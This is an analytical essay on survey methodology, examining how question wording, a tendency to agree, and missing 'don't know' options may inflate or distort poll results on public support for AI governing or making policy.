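Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the name given to the technology changes people's answers. In June 2018, they showed each of 2,000 American adults a randomly chosen statement that AI, robots, or both require careful management. Overall, 82% agreed, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. But few people object to careful management of anything, so the statement left little room for a difference to appear. The result is weak evidence about how wording affects answers to questions on who should govern.

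According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 64% of those asked about "artificial intelligence" thought social robots use it and 56% thought driverless cars do, but most did not think Google Search or Google Translate do. Chatbots have since changed what people think of as AI, so respondents in 2019 and 2025 may have had different things in mind even where the polls used the same word.

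Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues varied the system's name more widely in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021). In one experiment, 397 people each rated a system under one of ten names, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence" and "robot". In another, 622 people read about a manager or a system that assigns work to employees or evaluates them, with the system's name again varied at random. Langer and colleagues found that the name affects how complex people think a system is and how much they trust it.

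Both experiments concerned systems in general or at work, not in government. Still, they are a reason for caution when comparing IE University's "artificial intelligence algorithm", Rasmussen's "advanced AI system" and Pew's plain "AI". The word "advanced" may itself increase support, since it describes a better system than the ones people know.

Descriptions of AI affect support more clearly than the names used for it. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported AI more than people who read one comparing it to Pandora's box.

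The experiment closest to the subject of government is from Britain. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, the survey website that the Global Dialogues also use. Each participant read three descriptions of public services, covering tax, welfare and bail decisions. Each description came in one of three versions, chosen at random. In the first, humans did the work. The second described the work as done with AI and gave the benefits, and the third added a paragraph about one risk to the second. The risk was that the state would become dependent on the AI, that people couldn't properly contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Participants then said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or the current amount.

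After reading the human version, 45.4% of people wanted more AI, compared with 23% after reading about the benefits. Wuttke and colleagues interpret this difference as satisfied demand rather than a backlash, because people who had just read about a state using AI well had less reason to ask for more. Their interpretation is plausible, since reading about the benefits also raised trust in government, although people felt they had less control over government decisions.

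Adding a risk had a much larger effect. Between 65.6% and 70.5% then wanted less AI, depending on the risk. After the human version, 45.4% wanted more AI, so at most 54.6% wanted less. One paragraph about a risk raised opposition by at least 11 points, even though the text also listed the benefits. On a scale from 1 to 7, the feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 in the human version to 5.43 in the version about dependence.

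This experiment varied a description rather than the question, and participants spent at least 30 seconds on each text, far longer than a typical poll question takes. Its results suggest how much opinion can move when people consider an argument against AI in government. The Heartland poll, by contrast, gave respondents only arguments in favour.

### Do formed opinions resist wording?

Defenders of polls can reply that wording mostly moves people who have no firm view, so a sizeable majority or minority should remain when the wording changes. YouGov makes a similar point about the Convention, on which about a quarter of the British public typically answer "don't know". It expected wording to matter less on sending fighter jets to Ukraine, where only about one in six give that answer.

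Early in the Iraq war, CBS News and The New York Times found that more Americans thought the war was worth its costs when the question mentioned removing Saddam Hussein than when it mentioned only "the result of the war". In later polls the difference was small or absent. This fits the idea that opinions harden as people learn more, although the two wordings may also have come to mean the same thing once the war had turned out badly.

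The experiments with comparable figures support the reply only in part:

| Subject | Change in wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, 1941 | "Forbid" or "not allow" | 21 points |
| Speeches against democracy, 1970s | "Forbid" or "not allow" | about 25 points |
| Interracial marriage, 1989 | "Forbid" or "not allow" | 13 points |
| A communist's speech, 1989 | "Forbid" or "not allow" | 1 point |
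| Leaving the Convention | Reason to leave or neutral | 18 points |
| Staying in the Convention | Reason to stay or neutral | 13 points |
| Speech against religion, 1974 | With or without "the freedom" | 6 points |
| Careful management of AI, 2018 | AI, robots or both | about 0 points |

Americans in 1989 must have had views on interracial marriage, yet changing the verb in the question still moved the result by 13 points. Few people in 2018 can have thought much about how to manage AI, but changing the noun made no difference. Whether people have already formed an opinion therefore doesn't by itself determine whether wording has a large effect. The wording also has to give people a reason to answer differently, as the Heartland questions do.

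The strength of people's opinions gives a rough idea of how many might answer differently if the wording changed. Schuman and Presser found that people are fairly good at judging how strongly they feel, and that weak attitudes are more likely to change when the question is asked again. On AI control of policy, 20% of the Heartland respondents were strongly in favour, and 46% chose "somewhat" or weren't sure. If wording could change the answers of all of that 46% and nobody else, support could range from 20% to 66%.

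A more specific estimate has to rely on polling about another subject. If the Heartland wording inflated support as much as giving a reason to leave did in YouGov's treaty experiment, neutral wording would bring the 41% down to about 23%. Few people had settled views on either subject, but AI government is a stranger idea than leaving a treaty, and the phrase "take power away" may have lowered the original figure. A wording effect of 10 to 20 points seems a reasonable guess.

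Subtracting the 18 points found in YouGov's experiment from the 41% leaves 23%. In Pew's survey, at most 11% of under-40s could have wanted a big role for AI, even if nobody older did, so 23% is still about twice as high. Wording of this kind could therefore account for around half of the 41%, but probably not for all of the difference from Pew. The 18 points already include any effect of the agree-disagree format, so adding a separate estimate for people's tendency to agree could count that effect twice.

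## How much of the support comes from a tendency to agree?

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster shows them, so even a question that gives no reason to say yes can inflate support. This habit, called acquiescence, could affect every poll that asks people to accept or reject a single proposal. For example, it may have inflated the Global Dialogues result that 36.6% of participants think AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives.

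### Why people agree

Schuman and Presser, who repeated the "forbid" and "allow" experiment in the 1970s, also reviewed explanations for the tendency to agree. Some people may be agreeable by temperament or upbringing. Others may see the researcher as an authority and feel that disagreeing would be rude or presumptuous. People who don't know what to answer may also agree because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection.

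If acquiescence comes from temperament, it should add about the same amount to support on every subject. If it comes from saving effort, it should add most on subjects people have never considered, such as an AI legislature. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines whether chatbots share the habit, cites a 1999 estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect in people is around 10%.

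Acquiescence can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. Early researchers on authoritarian personalities concluded that less educated people were more authoritarian. *The American Voter* (1960) showed that less educated people were only more inclined to agree, and that the researchers had counted agreement with their statements as authoritarian.

### How reversed statements measure acquiescence

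To measure acquiescence, a pollster shows a random half of the sample a statement and the other half a reversed statement, which says the opposite. Someone who holds the belief should agree with the original or disagree with the reversed version. If nobody agreed out of habit, the two halves would show the same level of belief, apart from chance. The difference between them is the gap:

gap = share who agree with the claim − share who disagree with its opposite

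The political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts used this method in a 2023 study. In one survey, 24% of Americans agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, but only 12% disagreed with the opposite statement, that regular people do not need to be violent.

To correct the result, Hill and Roberts assume that acquiescence pushes both versions equally hard. It then adds some number of points to the first result and takes the same number away from the second:

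original result = true share + push
reversed result = true share − push

The gap is therefore twice the push, so the true share is the original result minus half the gap. In this example, that is 24 − 6 = 18%, the midpoint between the two results.

Hill and Roberts acknowledge that they haven't tested the assumption, and it may overstate support for unpopular ideas. Suppose instead that some people agree with any statement while everyone else answers sincerely. Subtracting half the gap then amounts to assuming that half of the people who agree with anything really hold the belief. If they are no more likely to hold it than anyone else, the true share is the reversed result divided by one minus the gap. For the question on violence, that is 12 ÷ 0.88, or about 14%.

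Under this second model, acquiescence distorts rare opinions most. If 10% of people agree with everything, a belief that 60% of the public holds shows up as 64%, but a belief that 5% holds shows up as 14.5%, almost three times its true level. Support for an AI government may well be similarly rare.

### How large the gaps are

Hill and Roberts asked 53 questions, most of them about political rumours and facts, in six surveys in the United States and China. For all but one question, measured belief was higher with the original statement than with the reversed one. For example, 64% agreed that the director of the FBI had told Congress about new emails of Hillary Clinton's shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% rejected the reversed statement. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove the effect.

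Hill and Roberts ran one of these surveys on the online platform Lucid in December 2020. Ornstein and colleagues reanalysed it and found an average gap of 14.7 points. In August 2025, they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the same platform, now called Lucid/Cint, and with 3,036 people from Bovitz–Forthright, a panel with a better record for answer quality. The average gap was 11.7 points on Lucid/Cint and 4.9 on Bovitz–Forthright.

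Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as earlier researchers had found. Correcting a coding error that affected 14 of 2,055 people reversed this result, so that people with postgraduate degrees had the largest gap. This reversal prompted the reanalysis. On the better panel, Ornstein and colleagues found no link between acquiescence and education. They concluded that the puzzling result came from careless and dishonest respondents on Lucid, some of whom probably didn't have the degrees they reported.

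A gap of about 5 points is therefore a better estimate of how much sincere, reasonably attentive people acquiesce, while a poor online sample might produce a gap of 12 to 15 points. No comparable measurement exists for the polls on AI in government, so it isn't clear where in this range they fall.

Ornstein and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people agree to save effort. One of their statements was about the widely publicised rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. On the better panel, the results for its two versions didn't differ significantly. That fits the effort explanation, since most Americans had heard the rumour and could judge it without guessing. However, people who did well on a short test of political knowledge acquiesced as much as those who did badly, which fits less well. Adding a "not sure" option didn't reduce the agreement either, and on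 the better panel the gap between versions was largest when people had that option.

Most of these gaps concern factual claims, such as whether Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and people who don't know the answer have to guess. The gap could be smaller for questions on AI in government, because nobody needs to know a fact to say who should govern. But Hill and Roberts also found sizable gaps on political principles. Besides the 12-point gap on violence, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, while only 52% disagreed with a version saying that candidates "need not" accept one.

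Part of that 28-point gap may come from the wording, because a person can think that candidates should concede without thinking they have to. But Hill and Roberts found that imperfect opposites like this one didn't explain their results, since the gaps were at least as large when the reversed version only added or removed the word "not".

### Comparing agreement with a choice

Pollsters can also estimate the tendency to agree by comparing an agree-disagree question with one that asks people to choose between positions on the same subject. YouGov did this with British attitudes to the war in Ukraine. It asked one random group whether they agreed that the government was "not doing enough to help the people of Ukraine", and 22% agreed. It asked a second group whether they agreed or disagreed with the same statement, and 24% agreed. A third group chose between too little help, too much and about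 the right amount, and 17% chose too little.

The agree-disagree format therefore added 5 to 7 points, though some of this may not be acquiescence. The third group could answer that the government was doing the right amount, and some people who mildly wanted more help may have chosen that. The effect could be larger for AI in government, because the public probably has less firm views on it than it had on Ukraine.

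Agreement was two points higher when the question included "or disagree", a difference within the range of chance. Judging by this result, the missing "or oppose" in the Heartland question probably made little difference.

### The Global Dialogues

Since 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project has held a round of the Global Dialogues about every two months. Participants spend up to an hour online, answering ordinary poll questions and joining a structured discussion in which they write their own answers and vote on those of others. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes how Prolific finds the participants. Prolific divides the world into regions and samples each in proportion to its population. In regions with many registered participants, it also balances the sample by sex and country. In regions with few, anyone in the region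 can take part until the places run out.

The sample is broad but does not fully match the world's population. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores the first seven rounds above 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continents, but only 0.34 for the combination of country, gender and age, where 1 is a perfect match. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* nonetheless describes the participants as a representative sample of the globe. Its account of the ninth round is more careful, stating that the survey is not "a nationally representative opinion poll".

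The share of respondents who think AI could make better decisions than their representatives has barely moved. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports 38% for three rounds of 2025 combined. The share in the ninth round was 36.6%, a drop smaller than the margin of error, so the slight rise over those three rounds didn't continue. A steady habit of agreeing would produce stable results like these just as easily as a settled opinion would.

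The ninth round also contains questions that ask participants to choose between options, so a habit of agreeing can't raise support for AI. On how to spend local taxes, 47.8% of participants preferred help from an AI and 28.0% preferred help from a human. The Collective Intelligence Project found that AI also ranked ahead of humans for local services, everyday administrative decisions and rules for online content. When asked how to handle community decisions, 49.7% preferred AI as an adviser. A tendency to agree therefore doesn't explain the preference for AI as an adviser.

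Support for AI that decides or speaks for people was much lower:

| What the AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Decide community matters on people's behalf | 3.7% |
| Attend a meeting in the participant's place | 9.5% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| Represent the participant's arguments | 26.6% |
| Write the participant's arguments | 30.6% |
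| Apply existing rules quickly, instead of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |

In the last row, a third of participants supported delegation even in a choice question, when the decision was routine and the alternative was a long meeting. The 3.7% is support for a much broader kind of delegation.

Participants most often ruled out AI decisions about punishment and law. Even supposing that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules. The 34.2% who didn't rule out AI deciding the rules may include people who were unsure or had rare exceptions in mind.

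A tendency to agree with statements can inflate opposition to AI as easily as support. In every demographic group the project measured, at least 45% agreed with a participant's statement that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. Some of them presumably agreed out of habit, just as some did with the statement that AI would decide better.

### The 58% figure

*How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* also gives 58% for trust. But the Project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, which uses the same surveys, gives 58% as the share who agreed AI could make better decisions.

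The 58% figure probably comes from another question. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. In the same round, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions. Banks also reports that 58% trust their chatbots, compared with 30% for elected representatives.

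If so, neither of the project's descriptions is quite right. Someone who trusts both a chatbot and elected officials may trust them equally, so the 58% who trusted their chatbot didn't all necessarily trust it more. Since 28% trusted elected officials, the two figures show only that at least 30% trusted their chatbot and didn't trust elected officials. The chatbot figure also varies between the project's pages. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* puts it at 50%, and Agnew, the project's research director, puts it at 56.6%.

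The mix-up makes a minority of 37% or 38% look like a majority without changing anyone's answer. The difference is about 20 points, larger than most errors that survey researchers worry about.

### How far the correction lowers the 36.6%

Nobody has published a reversed version of the question on better decisions, so its gap is unknown. The next table shows what the 36.6% would become if the gap were as large as in the experiments on rumours and facts. The third column subtracts half the gap. The last column shows the result if some people agree with anything and everyone else answers sincerely.

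| Source of the gap | Gap | After subtracting half the gap | If some people agree with anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better panel, 2025 | 4.9 points | 34% | 33% |
| Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 11.7 points | 31% | 28% |
| Lucid, 2020 | 14.7 points | 29% | 26% |

YouGov's experiment suggests a similar range. The format there raised support from 17% to 22% or 24%, an increase of 5 to 7 points. Subtracting those points leaves 30% to 32%. If the format instead inflates support in proportion, the corrected figure is 26% to 28%.

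Acquiescence of this size explains between 2 and 11 points of the 33-point difference between 36.6% and 3.7%. To explain the whole difference, about 34% of participants would have to agree with statements regardless of their content. That share is seven times the gap on the better panel and more than twice the largest average in the table.

Another result from the Global Dialogues makes such a high rate unlikely. According to *Democracy and AI*, 28% of participants in 2025 agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. People who agree with everything would have agreed with that too, so they can't have made up more than 28% of the sample. Even if all 28% agreed out of habit, about 14% of the remaining participants would still have to believe that AI makes better decisions for the total to reach 38%. This argument depends on habitual agreement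 being a fixed trait. If people agree mainly when a subject is unfamiliar, the rate could differ from one statement to the next.

Most of the fall to 3.7% must therefore have other causes, such as the difference between calling an AI competent and wanting to give it power. In the ninth round of the surveys, 48.7% said that a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. When people who feel that way agree that a machine would do better, they may mostly be complaining, without wanting to give it power.

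A tendency to agree may matter more when a poll's result is close to a threshold. IE University reported that 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Subtracting half the smallest gap in the table gives 48.5%, and subtracting half the largest gives about 44%, so a slight tendency to agree would be enough to create the majority. However, the poll asked people how they felt about the idea, from strongly in favour to strongly against, which may encourage agreement less than asking whether they agree with a statement.

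The Heartland poll sampled voters under 40, and Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among younger people and among people who were very conservative or very liberal. That political pattern would raise support at both ends of the scale, but in the Heartland poll support fell steadily from conservatives to moderates to liberals. The difference between conservatives and liberals must therefore come mainly from something else.

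### Reversed statements in surveys about AI

Surveys about AI rarely include reversed statements, and the most useful example concerns regulation. Between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked 1,099 American adults to rate two opposite statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was in favour of government regulation to slow AI development, and the other was against it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% agreed with the first statement and 37% agreed with the second.

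If 37% agreed with the opposed statement, at most 63% disagreed with it, which is at least 8 points below the 71% who agreed with the supportive one. Averaging the two figures puts corrected support at 67% at most. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also reports average ratings of 4.90 for the supportive statement and 3.40 for the opposed one. If everyone had answered consistently, the second would have been 3.10, as far below the midpoint of the scale as 4.90 is above it. The tendency to agree may have inflated support a little, but a clear majority remains after the correction.

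In this test, unlike in Hill and Roberts's, the same people rated both statements. Some may have noticed the contradiction and adjusted their answers, which would hide part of the tendency to agree. Others may have sincerely agreed with both, for example because they support safety testing but oppose limits on research. Bullock and colleagues used separate statements instead of a forced choice to capture such mixed preferences.

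The researchers flipped the scores of the reversed statement, then combined the two ratings with a third, on public campaigns to slow AI development. A tendency to agree raises two of the three scores and lowers the flipped one, so about two thirds of its effect cancels out. Their measure of support for banning advanced AI has no reversed statement, so the whole effect remains.

One drawback of reversed statements is that people find them harder to process. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked people to rate AI answers on political issues against five statements, such as "This AI response is fair". The only reversed statement, on whether the answer was biased against the participant's view, had the weakest correlation with the others. The paper attributes this to the extra mental effort that reversed statements require.

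People who overlook a "not" can create a gap in support between the original and reversed versions of a question, or hide one. If nobody agreed out of habit but one person in ten misread the reversed version, a belief that 80% hold would appear to have 74% support in that version, which looks like acquiescence. A belief that 20% hold would appear to have 26% support, making the gap negative. A minority believes that AI decides better than politicians, so misreading would tend to hide acquiescence and make the correction for it too small.

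The Collective Intelligence Project could measure the gap on its own question by showing half the participants a reversed statement, such as "AI could not make better decisions on my behalf than my elected representatives". A statement that representatives would decide better than AI would work poorly, because someone who thinks the two are equally good would disagree with both that statement and the original. With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so one round would detect a gap of 14.7 points but could easily miss one of 4.9. Combining three rounds would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points.

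## Do respondents have an opinion on the matter at all?

Some people who tell a pollster that they support AI lawmakers first hear of the idea in the poll question. If they had no opinion before the pollster asked, their answer is a non-attitude. People without an opinion may agree out of habit. They may also guess or work out an answer from the question's wording, and then they may oppose the proposal as easily as support it.

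### Opinions on laws that don't exist

Researchers can test whether people give opinions they don't hold by asking about something nobody can have a view on. Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about repealing the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law the researchers had made up. According to HuffPost's *Beware*, between 20% and 40% of people in their surveys gave an opinion on invented or unknown laws. At about the same time, Schuman and Presser asked about real but obscure bills, and roughly three in ten people gave an opinion.

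The interviewers in Bishop's surveys didn't tell people they could say they didn't know. When his team added the option "haven't thought much about this issue" in one experiment, the share who gave an opinion on the invented law fell from 24% to 4%.

People still give opinions on the fictitious Public Affairs Act online, where no interviewer is waiting for a reply. In 2013 HuffPost and YouGov offered 334 Americans an "unsure" option, and 15% gave an opinion anyway, 9% for repeal and 6% against. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 18% of Britons took a side when YouGov asked them, 9% each way, and that men were twice as likely as women to take a side.

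If 15% to 18% of the young voters in the Heartland poll made up an answer in the same way and split evenly, they would have supplied about 8 or 9 of the 41 points of support for AI control of policy, and as many of the 49 points of opposition. The true number could be higher, because the words "AI" and "lawmakers" give people more to base an answer on than "Public Affairs" does. An even split is also unlikely after a preamble that contains arguments for only one side. These points overlap with the 10 to 20 that the wording may have added, because wording most easily sways people without an opinion. Adding the two estimates together would therefore count some points twice.

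HuffPost and YouGov also showed that naming a politician can lead people to take sides on an issue they have no opinion about. They told one group of more than 600 people that President Obama wanted to repeal the invented law, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. They told another group that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, and 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. These people were objecting to a politician rather than to a policy. The Heartland question names no party, but it mentions unpopular politicians, so a respondent could support the AI out of dislike for them.

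In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that people in Britain who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on issues that didn't exist, while people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. Sturgis and Smith concluded that respondents decide what the question probably means and answer based on their party loyalties and the arguments of the day, rather than answering at random. The Heartland poll sampled likely voters, who tend to be more interested in politics than other adults, so its sample may contain fewer people who admit to having no view.

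### Averaging whatever comes to mind

The best-known account of how people build answers on the spot comes from Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people lack meaningful attitudes and choose almost at random. Zaller and Feldman thought that most people have too many ideas on a subject rather than none. They called these ideas "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and described answering in three steps:

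1. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. When a pollster asks a question, some of these considerations come to mind. Which ones do is partly a matter of chance, but those that a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to.
3. The person averages the considerations that have come to mind, and answers accordingly.

Someone who rarely thinks about a subject and has to answer a string of questions quickly may have only one consideration to draw on, while someone who often thinks about it has many to average.

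To test the model, Zaller and Feldman used interviews with 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom answered again in June. The interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Right after each answer, they asked some respondents what had gone through their minds. They asked the others to say what the question's main ideas brought to mind before answering it. Between 36% and 48% of the first group, depending on the issue, showed some sign of mixed views, as did about 75% of the second. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

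The thoughts that people reported after answering matched their answers closely, with correlations averaging 0.7 within one interview. But people may think of reasons to justify an answer they have just given, and Zaller and Feldman accept that the correlations alone don't prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

People asked about an AI lawmaker might think of a corruption scandal, a bill that took years to pass, a chatbot that invented a fact, or a film in which machines take over. A June 2025 Pew Research Center survey gives some evidence of what Americans think of unprompted. In it, 25% rated the benefits of AI for society as high or very high, and 57% rated the risks that way. When Pew asked some of those who saw high benefits for their main reason, 41% said AI makes people more efficient. None of Pew's categories for their reasons concerned government. Of those who saw high risks,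 17% mentioned human control of AI, and about half of these talked about AI taking over.

More Americans can readily give an objection to AI than a reason to welcome it, and the reasons in its favour are mostly about getting tasks done. The Heartland preamble connects that kind of reason to politics by mentioning Americans' unhappiness with the "effectiveness" of officials and politicians.

The table shows how much this could matter for a hypothetical voter who holds ten equally weighted considerations about AI lawmakers, four in favour and six against. If all ten came to mind, the voter would say no. The table gives how often the voter says yes when only some of them do. In the middle column, chance alone determines which ones. In the last column, the question has already brought one of the four favourable considerations to mind, such as a complaint about politicians.

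| Considerations that come to mind | Chance of a yes | Chance of a yes after a complaint about politicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 26% | 40% |
| 7 | 17% | 24% |
| All 10 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is an extreme case, because in the model a recent thought is only somewhat more likely to come to mind. But it shows why a preamble most influences people who have thought least about the issue. It also shows that even when the question is perfectly neutral, quick answers inflate support for a proposal people would reject on reflection and reduce support for one they would accept.

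### Should pollsters offer a "don't know" option?

Bishop's results suggest an easy remedy, which is to let people say they have no opinion. Survey researchers disagree about whether this improves a poll. Krosnick and colleagues analysed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990 and concluded in 2002 that a don't-know option mostly lets people avoid working out what they think. On their evidence, pollsters who offer it lose answers from people who do have views, and the remaining answers are no better. People may also use the option to hide views they expect others to dislike, as Adam Berinsky found in 2004 for racial integration. Many survey organisations have followed the advice to leave it out. The General Social Survey, for example, omits it from attitude questions that people answer by themselves, but lets them skip questions.

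Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice again online. They recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including a minimum wage, vaccine mandates and the estate tax. A random half also saw a don't-know option, and everyone could skip questions.

The half of respondents who were not offered a "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. The half who were offered it chose "don't know" or skipped 15% of the time. Unless everyone in the first group had a view on every policy, letting people skip questions does not identify those without one. The share choosing "don't know" ranged from about 6% on the most familiar subjects to 38.5% on the estate tax. One respondent said "don't know" on the estate tax and later had to answer without that option, then wrote to the researchers that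 the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

Average support for the policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it, and three of the eight lost their majority. But the balance between supporters and opponents moved by only about one point on average, which could be chance. This fits the argument of Krosnick and colleagues, since the people who chose the option were divided in much the same way as those who didn't.

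The exception was people who knew little about politics, the 18% who got at most one of five factual questions right. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when there was no don't-know option, but when there was one, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. Elkjær and Wlezien think that many uninformed people guess when they have to answer, which pulls the result towards 50%. On three of the eight policies, though, they found no such pull in this group.

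AI government is probably more like the estate tax than the minimum wage, because few people have discussed it. The poll most exposed to the problem is IE University's from 2021, in which 51% of Europeans favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm and respondents couldn't answer "I don't know". If 15% had chosen that answer, drawn from both sides in proportion to their size, support would have been 43%. If 38.5% had, it would have been 31%. Either way, supporters would still narrowly outnumber opponents, but IE University couldn't have announced that one in two Europeans wanted the change.

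Some Spaniards and Americans must have answered from something they already thought, if only about their own parliament. Support was 66% in Spain and 40% in the United States, and it would have been about 50% in both if everybody had guessed. The 51% result on its own could have come from guessing.

### What happens to the people who aren't sure

In the Heartland poll, 10% were not sure about AI control of policy, and 9% were not sure about each of the other two proposals. The 10% probably undercounts voters without a view, because Rasmussen Reports may have made "not sure" harder to choose than Pew did. Pew listed it among the answers, but Rasmussen's question on Donald Trump lists four answers and leaves it out, so people who took the poll by telephone may have had to volunteer it.

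Some researchers drop undecided respondents and recalculate the percentages, as a study of the UK and Japan did. This assumes the undecided would split the same way as everyone else. The table shows how dropping them would affect four results.

| Result | Not sure | In favour, everyone counted | In favour, undecided dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls most policy (Rasmussen Reports) | 10% | 41% | 46% |
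| AI plays any role in governing (Pew) | 13% | 27% | 31% |
| AI plays a big role in governing (Pew) | 13% | 4% | 5% |
| AI will one day be trustworthy enough to make important decisions for the respondent (Pew) | 33% | 13% | 19% |

Dropping undecided respondents changes support little when there are few of them, but in the last row it raises support by almost half. It also raises opposition on the same question, where the share saying AI will never reach that point goes from 54% to 81%. The result no longer includes the third of the public who told Pew they couldn't say.

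### How much people know about AI

In June 2025, 95% of American adults told Pew that they had heard or read something about AI, but only 47% had heard a lot. The share who had heard a lot had risen by about eight points a year from 26% in December 2022, so it may well be above half by now. In the same survey, 31% thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, and 38% thought they did so less than several times a week.

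These figures depend on people's own impressions, and many Americans in an earlier survey didn't realise that Google Search uses AI. A few researchers test knowledge directly. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries three factual questions. The correct answers were face recognition, the AI company Anthropic, and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio made with AI). Only people who got all three right counted as knowledgeable, and they were more in favour of regulating AI than the others.

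A test like this shows whether someone follows news about AI. To judge a proposal for AI lawmakers, a person would need to know, or at least have wondered, who would choose the system's goals, whether voters could remove it, and who could inspect its decisions. The Heartland questionnaire didn't cover these issues, so we can't tell whether the 41% had considered them.

### Can people hold firm views on something that doesn't exist?

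A good objection to treating answers about AI lawmakers like answers about the Public Affairs Act is that people can apply a principle to a political system nobody has built, but not to a law whose contents are unknown. Someone who believes that lawmakers should have to answer to voters already has a reason to reject an AI legislature, even without knowing how AI works. In Zaller and Feldman's model, that belief is a consideration that always comes to mind and outweighs the others.

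Pew's survey supports the objection. Of the ten uses of AI it covered, governing the country had the lowest share of respondents who were not sure, at 13%, compared with 14% for weather forecasting and 19% for choosing jurors. The differences between the lowest shares are too small to mean much, but if unfamiliarity made people unsure, governing should have had one of the highest shares. People seem to have found it easy to decide, and most decided against any role for AI.

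The same seven-country study provides a test of whether people's principles hold when the context changes, although it was about how governments should regulate AI, not whether AI should govern. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare, with the three subjects in random order. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 points more often than those aimed at innovation, and the gap was about the same whichever subject came first.

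Respondents' other preferences were only about 3 points wide and did depend on the order of the subjects. Their preference for government over technology firms was 3 to 4 points stronger when a subject came second or third than when it came first, a shift as large as the average preference itself. So the same respondents held one stable view and others that they partly formed during the survey. Few of them had probably thought about rules for AI in warfare before, yet they consistently applied a concern for safety to that subject. The wording could also explain the steady result, since "people's safety" is an attractive phrase in any context.

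Principles are more likely to explain opposition to AI government than support for it. Two thirds of respondents in the Global Dialogues said AI should never decide the rules, even if it were more accurate than humans, so their answer doesn't depend on how good AI is. Supporters can have a principle too, for example that power should go to whoever makes the best decisions. But to favor an AI legislature on that principle, they also have to believe that AI would decide better than lawmakers do, and the system they would be judging doesn't exist yet.

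### Is opposition better formed than support?

If opponents more often answer from a principle, they should feel more strongly than supporters, and in the Heartland poll they do. For each question, the table shows the share of each side's answers that were strong. The last row gives the same shares for the poll's opening question, on Donald Trump's performance as president.

| Question | Strong share of those in favour | Strong share of those against |
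|---|---|---|
| AI controls most policy | 20 of 41 points (49%) | 34 of 49 points (69%) |
| AI determines individual rights | 15 of 36 points (42%) | 38 of 56 points (68%) |
| AI controls the largest militaries | 15 of 35 points (43%) | 40 of 56 points (71%) |
| Trump's performance as president | 25 of 48 points (52%) | 38 of 50 points (76%) |

On AI control of policy, the difference is about 20 points, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. Counting only people with strong feelings changes the split from 41% versus 49% to 20% versus 34%. On rights and on the military, strong opponents outnumber strong supporters by more than two to one.

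The row on Trump makes this harder to interpret. Only 3% of young voters were unsure of their view of the president, but his opponents were still much more likely than his supporters to feel strongly. The gap was 24 points, slightly wider than on AI control of policy. The gap on AI may therefore reflect how these voters express dislike, and it can't by itself show that opponents of AI government had thought about the matter more.

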